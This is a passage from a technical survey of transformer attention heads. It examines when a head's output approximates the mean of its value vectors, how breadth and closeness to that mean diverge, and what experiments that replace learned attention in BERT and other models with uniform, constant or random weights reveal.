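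The effect is large at 512 tokens. By Carathéodory's theorem, the mean of any 512 vectors with 64 dimensions is also a weighted average of at most 65 of them. Weights on only 65 tokens have a k90 of at most 59, so a head in class III or even IV could in principle output the exact mean of the value vectors. A trained head is unlikely to produce such weights by chance for every text.

### Breadth is where training starts

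Ramsauer and colleagues also followed the heads of a smaller BERT through training, which took 1.45 million updates. The model had 12 layers with four heads each. Because it processed 128 tokens at a time, they divided the class boundaries by four, to 64, 16 and 4.

For roughly the first 9,000 updates, the heads were in class I. The loss then fell steeply, and most heads left that class at about the same time. Many heads in the middle layers moved to class IV between 9,000 and 10,000 updates and changed little afterwards. Heads in the last layers continued to drift towards class III, while most heads in the first layers kept averaging.

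Attention heads are broad by default, because the query and key matrices contain small random numbers before training, so all scores are close to zero and the weights are nearly equal. A head that is still broad at the end of training may have learned to average because averaging is useful, or it may just have kept the broad attention it started with.

The softmax itself makes it hard for a head to leave this state. Write $s_j$ for the scaled score of token $j$. The effect of a small change in that score on the weight of token $i$ is

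$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Ramsauer and colleagues tracked the overall size of this matrix of derivatives (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), because the training signal for the queries and keys passes through it. With equal weights on $n$ tokens and none on the others, its size is $\sqrt{n-1}/n$. This gives 0.5 for two tokens but only 0.09 for 128. For a head with all its weight on one token it is zero, which fits their observation that class IV heads hardly change once they have formed. Averaging heads do get a signal, but a weak one, so they could stay broad for a long time even if a narrower pattern would serve the model better.

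*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a similar steep fall in the loss of a BERT model. Specialised heads first learned to attend to a word's syntactic neighbours, such as the verb that an object belongs to, and the model's predictions then began to reflect grammar. This suggests that some of the heads that narrowed their attention in the run by Ramsauer and colleagues were learning syntax. The timing is similar, but the two studies measured different things in different models, so the connection is only plausible.

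Whether syntactic heads emerge also depends on the amount of training data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models from scratch on datasets of different sizes and evaluated each at the point where its loss on unseen text was lowest. They measured how often each model's best head gave its strongest attention to a word's grammatical parent. This score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. With too little data, syntactic heads did not emerge even at the point of lowest loss.

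They also analysed a simplified attention layer that has to find one informative token among random ones. Its heads learn strong features first and need more data to learn weaker ones. By analogy, a head in a language model could remain unspecialised because its training text contained too few examples of a pattern it might have learned. The BERT that Clark and colleagues examined was trained on 3.3 billion tokens, which was clearly enough for syntactic heads to form but may have been too little for some weaker patterns. Catteau and colleagues did not measure breadth, and a head can score badly on syntax without being broad, for instance by attending mostly to a separator token.

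Training has certainly changed some of BERT's low-layer heads. Three heads in layer 2 nearly ignore later tokens, which requires large differences between scores, and small random matrices do not produce these. But it isn't clear that these three heads are broad, because the histograms of Pascual and colleagues add up attention over many tokens. A head that picked a different earlier token each time could produce the same histogram as one that averaged over all of them. The GPT-2 head that spreads its weight almost evenly is clearly broad, but it isn't clear whether training made it so, because a head that learned to average and one that learned nothing would both have nearly equal weights.

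## When a head's output is close to the mean of its values

The BERT and GPT-2 studies measured how heads spread their attention weights, but whether a head's output is close to the mean of its values also depends on the value vectors. A head can attend very broadly and still produce an output that isn't close to the mean. The output of a head that attends to a single token can be almost exactly the mean if that token's value vector is close to it.

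### The gap between output and mean

Write $\bar v$ for the mean of the $N$ values a head can read. An exact average gives every token a weight of $1/N$, so the distance between the head's output and the mean comes from the differences $a_i - 1/N$:

$$o - \bar v = \sum_i \left(a_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\right) v_i$$

These differences add up to zero, because both sets of weights add up to one. Subtracting the same vector from every value therefore changes nothing, and choosing $\bar v$ as that vector gives

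$$o - \bar v = \sum_i \left(a_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)(v_i - \bar v)$$

The difference between a head's output and the mean of its values is $N$ times the covariance between the weights and the values, where $N$ is the number of tokens the head attends over. Uneven weights therefore move the output away from the mean only if the extra weight tends to go to a particular kind of value. For example, a head that gives each noun twice the weight of each other word still outputs the exact mean if the nouns have the same average value as the other words.

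The identity also explains why weights of one half on "The" and "flooded" gave the exact mean in the earlier four-token example. The differences from equal weights are +0.25 for "The" and "flooded" and −0.25 for "river" and "bank". When each difference is multiplied by the distance of that token's value from the mean, the products sum to zero.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared distance of the values from $\bar v$, and let $N_{\text{eff}}$ be the effective number of tokens, $1/\sum_i a_i^2$. The squared differences $(a_i - 1/N)^2$ add up to $1/N_{\text{eff}} - 1/N$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared gap between the head's output and $\bar v$ is at most $\sigma^2(N/N_{\text{eff}} - 1)$.

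For 512 tokens and an effective number of 256, this maximum is $\sigma^2$, so the output can be as far from the mean as a typical single value. A head that divides its weight equally among half the tokens reaches the maximum if every value in that half is the same vector and every value in the other half is the negative of that vector.

### Weights that have nothing to do with the values

The gap is usually much smaller if the weights are unrelated to the values, as though someone had shuffled them among the tokens at random. Squaring the gap identity gives one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens. Averaged over all shuffles, the pair terms contribute only a factor of $N/(N-1)$, which leaves

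$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o - \bar v\|^2 \approx \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{eff}}} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With $N = 512$ and $N_{\text{eff}} = 256$, the expected squared gap is $\sigma^2/512$, so the gap is about 4% of $\sigma$. A gap this small can still matter, because the part of the mean that is specific to the text can be just as small. Let $\mu$ be the average value vector over many texts. If the values in a text are independent draws from one distribution, the expected squared distance between $\bar v$ and $\mu$ is also $\sigma^2/512$, so the head's error is as large as the text-specific part of the mean.

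A head whose effective number of tokens is half of a 512-token context would look broad in the usual measurements. If its scaled scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the effective number among $N$ tokens is about $N e^{-s^2}$, so an $s$ of 0.83 halves it. The head's k90 would then be about 345, well inside the broadest class of Ramsauer and colleagues. To keep the error below 10% of the text-specific part, the head would need an effective number of at least 507, which requires an $s$ of about 0.1 or less.

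Tokens in a real text are not independent, though, and this reduces a broad head's relative error. The values of the words in an article on football may all share a small component in one direction. This shared component cancels in the gap identity but adds to the text-specific part of the mean. If its squared length is 1% of $\sigma^2$, the error in the example falls from 100% of the text-specific part to about 40%.

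Some evidence suggests that values share a component. In *SparQ Attention*, Ribar, Chelombiev and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly values correlate along the sequence in Llama 2 7B, using 40 question-answering prompts. Their correlation ratio exceeded the level for random data by 0.256. Between different prompts, the excess was 0.143, so some of what the values share is probably common to many texts. They did not separate this common part from the part specific to one text, and it is the second that would make a broad head's average more informative.

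### Narrow but near the mean, broad but far from it

Two invented examples show how far breadth and closeness to the mean can come apart.

A head can put most of its weight on one token and still produce an output close to the mean of its values. For example, suppose a head reads 100 tokens, half with the value (10, 0.1) and half with (10, −0.1), so the mean is (10, 0). The head gives a weight of 0.901 to one token of the first kind and 0.001 to each of the other 99, so its effective number of tokens is only 1.2. Its output is (10, 0.09), which differs from the mean by less than 1% of the mean's length.

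In the second case, a head reads 512 tokens. The value is (0, 1) for 511 of them and (1000, 0) for the other. The head gives the token with the long value vector a weight of 2/513 and every other token 1/513, so the weights are almost equal, with an effective number of 511. The mean of the values is about (1.95, 1.00), but the output is about (3.90, 1.00). An extra weight of only about 0.2% of the total on the long vector therefore produces a gap that is 89% of the length of the mean.

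### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Cosine similarity is a poor measure of how close an output is to the mean when all values share a large common component, because every weighted average then points in nearly the same direction.

Suppose a head reads 512 tokens. Their values share a component that is the same in every text and has length $3\sigma$, and are otherwise independent. The table shows typical results when the attention weights are unrelated to the values.

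| Effective number of tokens | Cosine with the mean | Cosine after subtracting $\mu$ | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 256 | 0.9999 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.13 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 22.6 |

The last row shows a head that retrieves one token. Its cosine similarity with the value mean is 0.95, but would be 0.04 without the common component. A threshold of 0.9 would classify every head in the table as an averaging head.

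The remedy is to subtract $\mu$ from both the output and the mean, and then to compare the gap with what remains of the mean:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\|o - \bar v\|}{\|\bar v - \mu\|}$$

The subtraction leaves the numerator unchanged but removes the common component from the denominator. A relative error of 0 means the head's output equals the mean of its values. A head that always outputs $\mu$, whatever the text, has a relative error of 1, even though its raw cosine similarity in this example would be 0.9999.

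In the first counterexample, if (10, 0) is the average in every text, the only text-specific content in the head's output is the 0.09 from the selected token, so by this measure the head is retrieving after all.

In a left-to-right model, $\mu$ should be the average of $\bar v$ at the same position in many texts, because the range of the mean changes with position. The ratio can become very large when $\bar v$ is very close to $\mu$, so it is safer to sum the squared gaps over many tokens, divide by the sum of the squared denominators, and then take the root. The vectors should also be multiplied by $W_O$ first, so that differences the output matrix removes don't count. The gap identity still holds because that map is linear.

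### What studies of value vectors and outputs have measured

The lengths of value vectors have been measured in BERT. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced norm-based analysis, which multiplies each token's attention weight by the length of its projected value $W_O v_i$. The product is the length of the vector the token contributes to the residual stream. They applied this analysis to 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used.

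Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, in layer 2, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. If the long vector in the second counterexample were 13 times as long as the others instead of 1,000 times, the gap would fall from 89% of the length of the mean to 2.5%. So a single long vector is a much smaller problem in BERT than in that example, although it would matter more if the other values pointed in different directions and partly cancelled each other out.

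The lengths also depend on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its projected value, but almost none (0.06) between rarity and attention weight. If the values of a head with equal weights follow this overall pattern, rare words contribute more to the mean than common ones. The correlations come from averages over all of BERT's heads, so individual broad heads in the first layers may differ.

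For the separator token, attention weight and value length were negatively correlated (−0.69), which supports the view that heads attend to it as a way of adding very little. If separators take half the weight, their values are close to zero, and the remaining weight is spread evenly, the output is about half the mean of the other values. Cosine similarity would not detect this difference because it ignores length.

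Researchers still weight attention by value length. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) do so in 67 models. In one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they compared the attention each token receives with how strongly a small change to that token would affect the model's predictions. The correlation was 0.635 with the length weighting and 0.534 without it. *Expected Attention* (2025) uses the same product of weight and length to estimate each stored token's importance. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) measures the average length of each head's whole output.

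None of these lengths shows whether an output is near the value mean, because two long contributions can cancel, and an output with the same length as the mean can point in a different direction.

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, computed the dot product between a BERT head's outputs at every pair of positions in texts of 128 tokens. In the first layers, the most similar pairs were spread over the whole text, almost regardless of distance. In the middle layers they were mostly neighbours, and in the last layers they tended to lie within one sentence.

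The pattern in the first layers is compatible with averaging. The value mean is the same at every position in BERT, so an exact averaging head would produce 128 identical outputs. But a large common component could also make outputs similar at any distance. The variation of a head's outputs between positions would give a minimum for its average gap, since outputs that differ can't all equal the mean. This variation can be computed from the dot products if they include each output's product with itself, but Halevi and colleagues set those entries to zero and looked at the highest of the others.

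Few studies have directly measured how far each head's output is from the mean of its values. The norm-based studies and the study of output similarity do not report this distance, so it is still largely unknown how many of the broad heads in BERT and GPT-2 have outputs close to the mean.

### Replacing the unread tokens with their mean

Work on faster text generation provides some indirect evidence. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and its heads reread them for every new token, which takes up much of the time when the text is long. Sparse attention saves time by reading only the tokens likely to get the most weight.

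SparQ Attention, the method of Ribar and colleagues, first estimates the weights from a few components of each key. It then reads the most important tokens in full and uses the value mean in place of the rest:

$$\hat o = \alpha\, o_{\text{read}} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the estimated share of the attention weight on the tokens the method reads, and $o_{\text{read}}$ is the output computed from those tokens alone. Let $o_{\text{rest}}$ be the weighted average of the unread values. If $\alpha$ is correct, the error is $(1-\alpha)(o_{\text{rest}} - \bar v)$. If the method dropped the unread tokens, the error would be $(1-\alpha)(o_{\text{rest}} - o_{\text{read}})$. Filling in the mean is therefore better when $o_{\text{rest}}$ is closer to the overall mean $\bar v$ than to $o_{\text{read}}$.

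On the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, Llama 2 13B scored 80.8% with full attention. With SparQ, it scored 80.7% when transferring half the data and 74.9% when transferring an eighth. With H₂O, a method that permanently discards tokens, it scored 73.2% and 63.0% at the same two levels. But these results are for SparQ as a whole, and much of its advantage over H₂O may come from how it selects tokens.

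Ribar and colleagues tested the filling step separately only on Llama 2 7B, where it improved performance, but they plot the gain without giving a figure for it. They left the step out for Llama 3 and Mistral, in which several heads share keys and values, because such models did better without it. Llama 3 8B still scored 78.3% with an eighth of the data, compared with 81.2% for full attention. It is therefore uncertain how much accuracy the value mean recovers by itself, and in some models it lowers accuracy.

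Later methods use the means of smaller groups. *Multipole Attention for Efficient Long Context Reasoning* (2025) clusters tokens with similar keys and reads the tokens in some clusters individually. It replaces each of the other clusters with the mean of its values, weighted by the cluster's estimated share of attention. On the long-document benchmark LongBenchV2, a 14-billion-parameter model using this method read 512 tokens individually and lost no accuracy overall. The method did better than one that read the same number of tokens and dropped the rest.

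A plain mean can still be too crude. The weights on the omitted tokens depend on the query, so a stored summary cannot reproduce their contribution exactly for every future query (*ResKV*, 2026). *Multipole Semantic Attention* (Mitchell and Kersting, 2025) groups queries as well as keys, and weights the values in each key cluster by the attention of a typical query from the query group. In their 1-billion-parameter model, this reduced the error of the cluster summaries by a factor of 3.7 to 5.6 compared with grouping only the keys.

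*ClusterAttention* (Nordenram and Dittmann, 2026) derives a formula for the error of cluster means, which has two terms. The first is the covariance between weights and values within each cluster. The second arises because the exponential of a cluster's average score is lower than the average of the exponentials, so the method gives the cluster too little weight. If a single cluster contains the whole context and none of it is read exactly, the formula reduces to the gap identity. In limited tests on the image model DINOv2, the covariance term was about ten times as large as the other.

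On DINOv2, filling in the cluster means improved the results at every setting when the clusters grouped similar keys, but worsened them when Nordenram and Dittmann assigned tokens to clusters at random. Random clusters all have means close to the overall mean, so the random case is the most similar to filling in $\bar v$. It also leaves little room to improve the results, because tokens from randomly chosen clusters already resemble the ones left out. Heads in language models may behave differently.

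Language models differ in how much there is to recover. In *Stratified Sparse Attention*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested an idealised method that attends only to the 2% of tokens with the highest exact scores. The table shows accuracy on difficult long-context tasks.

| Model and context length | Full attention | Highest-scoring 2% only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 tokens | 88.8 | 78.8 |
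| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | 71.3 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, 32,000 tokens | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, 128,000 tokens | 91.3 | 91.4 |

The remaining 98% of tokens matter a great deal for Llama on these tasks and hardly at all for Qwen. Joshi and colleagues approximate their contribution with a sample instead of a mean. Sampling tokens in proportion to their scores gave a smaller error than sampling them uniformly, because the weights on these tokens are very uneven. By the gap identity, the mean still works with uneven weights unless the weights vary together with the values, but Joshi and colleagues did not test this.

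These methods also give little evidence about whether a head averages. If a head has 95% of its weight on the tokens it reads, the factor $1-\alpha$ reduces any error in the rest to a twentieth, so filling in the mean can work very well even for a head that mainly retrieves.

A small error in a head's output doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model. Ruiz Williams (2026), in *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding*, kept between 97 and 769 tokens from contexts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens in Qwen2-0.5B. In all 60 runs, the model's 128-token output differed from its output with full attention. But in seven of the nine settings that kept at least 193 tokens, the median perplexity on the original continuation changed by no more than 5%. *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity* (2026) challenges the assumption that a more accurate attention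 output always brings the model's final output closer to the original.

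## Replacing learned attention with a fixed average

Few researchers have measured how far a head's output lies from the mean of its values, but several have forced heads to output that mean, or some other fixed mixture, and measured how the model's performance changes. This substitution is the most direct way to test whether a model needs a head's attention weights to depend on the input, but it is weaker evidence about what the head was doing before the replacement.

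### Frozen models, retrained models and models trained from scratch

Researchers can run the test in three ways, and success means something different in each.

- Replacement in a frozen model. The experimenter changes the attention weights of some heads and leaves every other parameter alone. If the loss barely rises, the trained model did not need those heads to select tokens, at least on the texts in the test and with all its other heads intact. If the loss does rise, one possible reason is that later layers had never met such outputs before.
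- Replacement followed by retraining. The other parameters can now adapt, so unfamiliar outputs no longer explain a failure. Success is harder to interpret, because the model may have moved the head's work to other heads.
- Training from scratch with fixed weights. Success shows that a network can solve the task without input-dependent attention weights. An ordinary transformer may still solve the same task by retrieval.

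In a frozen model, switching a head to equal weights changes its output by $\bar v - o$, the gap from the previous section with its sign reversed. A head whose output already equals the mean therefore passes this test automatically. But a head with a large gap also passes if later layers don't use the difference, or if another head supplies the same information. So passing can show that the model doesn't need the head to select tokens, but not that the head was averaging.

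### Equal weights in one layer of BERT

The July 2020 version of the Hopfield paper contains the experiment closest to the claim about broad heads. Ramsauer and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in one layer of a trained BERT at a time, which makes all scores equal, so each token gets a weight of $1/N$. They kept the value and output matrices and left the other layers unchanged. They measured perplexity on about 500 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

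Altering the first layer hardly changed perplexity. Lower layers were generally less sensitive than higher ones, and altering the last layers did much more harm than altering the first or middle layers. The paper plots the perplexity for each layer but doesn't give the figures.

Equal weights are a drastic change for a whole layer. If $\bar x$ is the mean of the vectors entering the layer, and $h$ runs over its heads, the attention part of the layer now computes

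$$\sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\, \bar x$$

Ignoring constant bias terms, the heads' combined output is one matrix multiplied by one vector, so the twelve heads act as a single head. In the first layer, this output summarizes which words the text contains, and the layer adds it equally to every token.

BERT tolerates this in layer 1, which is strong evidence that its predictions on ordinary text depend little on selection there. But the test can miss heads that do select. Clark and colleagues found a next-token head in BERT's first layer. If the model in this experiment had a similar head, equal weights destroyed that head's pattern while barely hurting the model's predictions. Next-token heads in higher layers may have compensated.

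The experiment also doesn't compare using a fixed average with removing the first layer's attention output altogether, so we can't tell whether the model uses the average or would perform just as well without it.

The opposite error is possible in higher layers. If a head contributes little because it attends mostly to a separator token, equal weights would make it add the mean of all the values instead. The loss could then rise even though the head had retrieved nothing.

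### A BERT layer that predicts brain activity better

In an earlier experiment, equal attention weights seemed to improve BERT. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one word every half second. They gave the same words to BERT and fitted a linear model to predict the scans from the vectors in one of BERT's layers. They scored the linear model by whether they could use its predictions to identify which of two passages a person had been reading.

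They then made the attention in that layer uniform and repeated the analysis. With this change, layers 1 to 6 predicted brain activity better than the original layers did for contexts of up to 25 words. Most deeper layers predicted it worse.

However, Toneva and Wehbe not only set $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero, which makes the attention weights equal, but also replaced $W_V$ with the identity matrix. In each BERT-base layer, the twelve heads' value matrices form one 768 by 768 matrix. If that matrix is the identity, each head averages its own 64 components of the incoming vectors, without any learned transformation. The output matrix then receives vectors unlike those it received in training. The improvement might come from the equal weights, from the new values or from both. Separating the two effects would require testing one version with equal weights and the learned value matrix, and another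 with the learned attention weights and the identity matrix.

Toneva and Wehbe also tested whether the altered models could still predict grammar. In each of 13 tasks, BERT had to choose between two forms of a word, such as "is" and "are", to match a noun elsewhere in the sentence. They report that altered models did significantly better than the original in eight tasks. Two of these gains came from the model with uniform attention in layer 1, two from the model with it in layer 2, and four from the model with it in layer 6. Each of these models did worse than the original on some other tasks.

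Averaged over the 13 tasks, the original model scores 88.5%, while the models with layer 1, 2 or 6 altered score 88.3%, 88.2% and 88.8%, respectively. With layer 11 altered, the score is 86.2%. These averages show that changing one low layer does little harm on tasks that depend on particular words, but they don't show a general improvement in grammar.

Layer 6 lies in the part of BERT where narrow heads and attention to the separators are common, yet replacing its learned attention with uniform attention did no harm overall. This makes it hard to treat a harmless replacement as proof that the original heads were averaging.

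### Constant weights that are mostly local

Equal weights are only one kind of fixed weights. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced each head's weights with the head's own average pattern. For a head $h$ and a collection of texts $D$, they computed

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D} A_i^h$$

where $A_i^h$ is the table of attention weights the head produces on text $i$, with a row for each current token and a column for each token it reads. The head then used $C^h$ on every text.

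They applied this method, called PAPA, to BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. They froze the language model and trained a small classifier on top of it for each of six tasks, so the classifier could adapt to the altered vectors but the language model's layers could not.

With all heads replaced, scores fell by 8% on average relative to the original model. With half the heads replaced, scores hardly changed in most cases and sometimes rose. Models that started with higher scores lost more.

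The results for the smaller RoBERTa differ widely between tasks, which an average over tasks hides. The last column gives the share of the heads' benefit that remains, where 0% is the score without any attention output and 100% is the original score. These shares are rough, especially for paraphrase, because the published scores have only two decimals.

| Task | Learned weights | Average pattern | Distance-based pattern | No attention output | Benefit kept |
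|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between two sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 100% |

Constant weights keep nearly all of the benefit of attention for parts of speech and named entities, where a word's neighbours often determine the answer. They keep the least for inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on inference drops 12% relative to the original, nearly as much as the 15% drop from removing attention completely.

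These results are poor evidence of averaging, because most of the constant patterns are local. In about 90% of the heads, the average pattern is concentrated around the diagonal, so each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours. About 40% of heads, including some of these, put most of their weight on BERT's start token or a separator, or on RoBERTa's equivalents. Hassid and colleagues moved the separators to fixed positions before the experiment, so an idle head could keep attending to them under a constant pattern and add almost nothing, whereas equal weights would have forced it to add something.

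A broad pattern in $C^h$ wouldn't prove averaging either, because a head that retrieves one word in every text, but at varying positions, looks broad once its weights are averaged over many texts. The histograms of Pascual and colleagues have the same problem.

The closest Hassid and colleagues came to testing equal weights was the distance-based pattern in the table, a form of windowed averaging in which a token's weight falls with its distance from the current token. They used the same pattern for every head. On four of the six tasks it did hardly better than removing attention, but it recovered much of the loss for named entities. A frozen model therefore needs the particular constant pattern each head had developed, not just some mixing of nearby words.

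They also looked for the heads that are easiest to replace. During a preliminary run, each head used a learned mixture of its real weights and its constant pattern:

$$B_i^h = \lambda^h A_i^h + (1-\lambda^h)\,C^h$$

They then replaced the heads with the smallest $\lambda^h$ first. On the inference task, this order preserved more accuracy than replacing heads from the lowest layer up. If the lowest layers contained all the heads that don't need input-dependent weights, the layer order should have preserved about as much.

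Predicting hidden words was harder for the altered models than any of the six tasks. Replacing all heads raised the log perplexity by 1 to 1.5 in the models trained on that objective, which multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues suspect that these models are so specialised in predicting hidden words that they adapt badly to changes. As evidence, they point to ELECTRA, which was trained on a different objective and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at this task before the change (3.51, compared with about 2 for the others), so its performance also had less room to get worse.

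### Gaussian heads

The success of equal weights in BERT's first layer led Ramsauer and colleagues to train a model that never had ordinary attention there. Their Gaussian heads place the $N$ token positions at evenly spaced points $s_1, \dots, s_N$ between −1 and 1. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{z_i}\exp\!\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{s_j-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right)$$

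where $z_i$ makes the weights sum to one. Training sets the centre $\mu_i$ and the width $\sigma_i$ for each position. After that, the weights are the same for every text.

A Gaussian head has $2N$ parameters for its weights, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the context. An ordinary head has $2 d_k d_y$ parameters in its query and key matrices, where $d_k$ is the size of the keys and $d_y$ is the size of the vectors entering the layer. For BERT-base, with $N = 512$, $d_k = 64$ and $d_y = 768$, the Gaussian head has 1,024 parameters and the ordinary head has 98,304, which is 96 times as many (the paper reports 95.5). The difference shrinks as the context grows, and the two counts would be equal at 49,152 tokens.

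They trained a small BERT with these heads in its first layer, only to predict hidden words. They report that performance did not fall substantially and that learning followed a similar course. They support this with a plot of learning curves but do not quantify the difference in the text.

Gaussian heads are broad at the start of training, with an effective number of tokens of at least about 84 out of 128, given the ranges used for the initial centres and widths. But training could have narrowed some of them into previous-token heads. Neighbouring points are only 0.016 apart in a 128-token text, so a width of 0.005 would give almost 99% of the weight to a single token. To credit the result to averaging, one would need to see the widths after training or a run with equal weights throughout.

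Ramsauer and colleagues compare their design with the Random Synthesizer of Tay and colleagues (2020), which learns a separate weight for each pair of positions. That requires $N^2$ parameters per head, or 262,144 for 512 tokens, more than an ordinary head has. The learned weights can form any constant pattern, including an exact average. FNet and gMLP, from the same period, also mix tokens the same way for every input, and Hassid and colleagues cite both as competitive with attention.

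In machine translation, *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) replaces learned attention in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence, with fixed patterns based on position. Translations were consistently competitive with those from learned attention, and better when there was little training data. But according to the paper, heads based only on nearby words may make it harder to tell which sense of an ambiguous word is meant, because the clue can be far away. Both these patterns and the Gaussian ones that You and colleagues (2020) proposed for translation are local, so neither study tests an average over the whole context.

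### Which tasks survive fixed weights

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares tasks directly, using several variants of the Llama architecture trained from scratch. One variant, Frozen-QK, leaves the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. Another, MixiT, has no queries or keys. Its attention weights are fixed random numbers, the same for every text.

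The table shows accuracy in per cent, except in the last two rows, which give perplexity converted from the published logarithms.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the value paired with a key | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Following a chain of earlier occurrences | 99.99 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
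| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.8 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Educational web text (perplexity) | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

Fixed weights are enough when the relevant tokens are always in the same places, as in addition, or when the answer depends on the words as a group, as with the sentiment of a review. They fail when the model has to find a token by its content. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must give the matching value. Picking a value from the context at random would be right about 13% of the time, so MixiT's 11.2% accuracy is no better than guessing.

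A plain average fails here because it preserves information about which symbols occurred, but not which went together. A text with the pairs A–1 and B–2 contains the same four symbols as one with A–2 and B–1, so their value means in the first layer are identical, even if each symbol's vector includes information about its position. Later layers therefore can't use the mean to recover the pairs.

A fixed pattern that attends to the previous token could solve part of this problem. It would copy each key to the position of its value, where the MLP could combine the two into one vector. A later layer would then average over pairs rather than single symbols. If there were only a few pairs, the MLP at the last position might recover the right value from that average and the query. Constant weights therefore don't make retrieval strictly impossible for a network of several layers, but MixiT did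 not learn it, and its accuracy fell quickly as the number of pairs grew.

MixiT's perplexity was 2.6 times the standard model's on Wikipedia and 2.8 times on web text. Dong and colleagues attribute this to its lack of induction heads, which need attention weights that depend on the input.

Although Frozen-QK came much closer to the standard model, it doesn't show that language models can work with fixed attention weights. Its query and key matrices are fixed, but its attention weights still depend on the vectors that these matrices multiply. Training shaped those vectors until the random matrices produced useful scores. In the retrieval task, a head in the first layer learned to attend to the previous token and a head in the second layer learned to attend to the right answer, which together make an induction head. So a head can learn to retrieve even when its query and key matrices never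 change.

Fixed attention weights also made it harder to store facts in the model itself. Trained on 262,144 random pairs, the standard model memorised all of them, MixiT 67%, and Frozen-QK 69%. A version with frozen MLPs memorised only 19%, so this kind of memory, knowledge stored during training, depends mostly on the MLPs.

### Why random mixing is not averaging

MixiT fixes the weights, but they are far from equal. In the formula that Dong and colleagues give, the output at token $j$ is

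$$o_j = v_j + \sum_i (w_{ij} - \bar w_j)\,v_i$$

where the $w_{ij}$ are small random numbers, positive or negative, and $\bar w_j$ is their mean. Each token keeps its own value and adds a random mixture of all the values. The coefficients in this mixture sum to zero, so the value mean can be subtracted from every $v_i$ in the sum without changing the result. The mixture contains only the differences between the values and their mean, which is exactly the part that an averaging head leaves out.

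Dong and colleagues chose this design because repeated mixing can make all tokens look alike. They compared MixiT with a random transformer like Zhong and Andreas's, whose only trainable parts are the first and last steps, converting tokens to vectors and back. As depth increased from 2 to 32 layers, the covariance between the final vectors of different tokens rose from 0.002 to 0.054 in the random transformer but stayed between about 0.001 and 0.003 in MixiT.

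Equal weights throughout a bidirectional model would carry the same risk, since every layer would add one shared vector to all tokens. A single averaging layer at the bottom of BERT avoids this risk because the layers above it can still treat tokens differently. MixiT's failures therefore show what is lost when no head can respond to the input, but not that any particular broad head in an ordinary model must do so.

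In MixiT, each head has its own random mixture, and adding heads improved accuracy on addition and parentheses, though not on Yelp reviews. By contrast, twelve heads that weight all tokens equally use the same mean, so adding more gives later layers no new mixture.

### Redundant heads and rare inputs

Testing one layer at a time can miss work that several layers share. If two heads can each find the same word, replacing one does no harm, but replacing both may do a lot. Consistent with this, Hassid and colleagues found that replacing half of the heads had little effect, while replacing all of them made the prediction of hidden words much worse. Ramsauer and colleagues altered only one layer of BERT at a time, so their experiment does not show how the model would perform with averages in, say, its first three layers together. If it performed as well as the original, redundancy among those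 layers could no longer explain the single-layer result.

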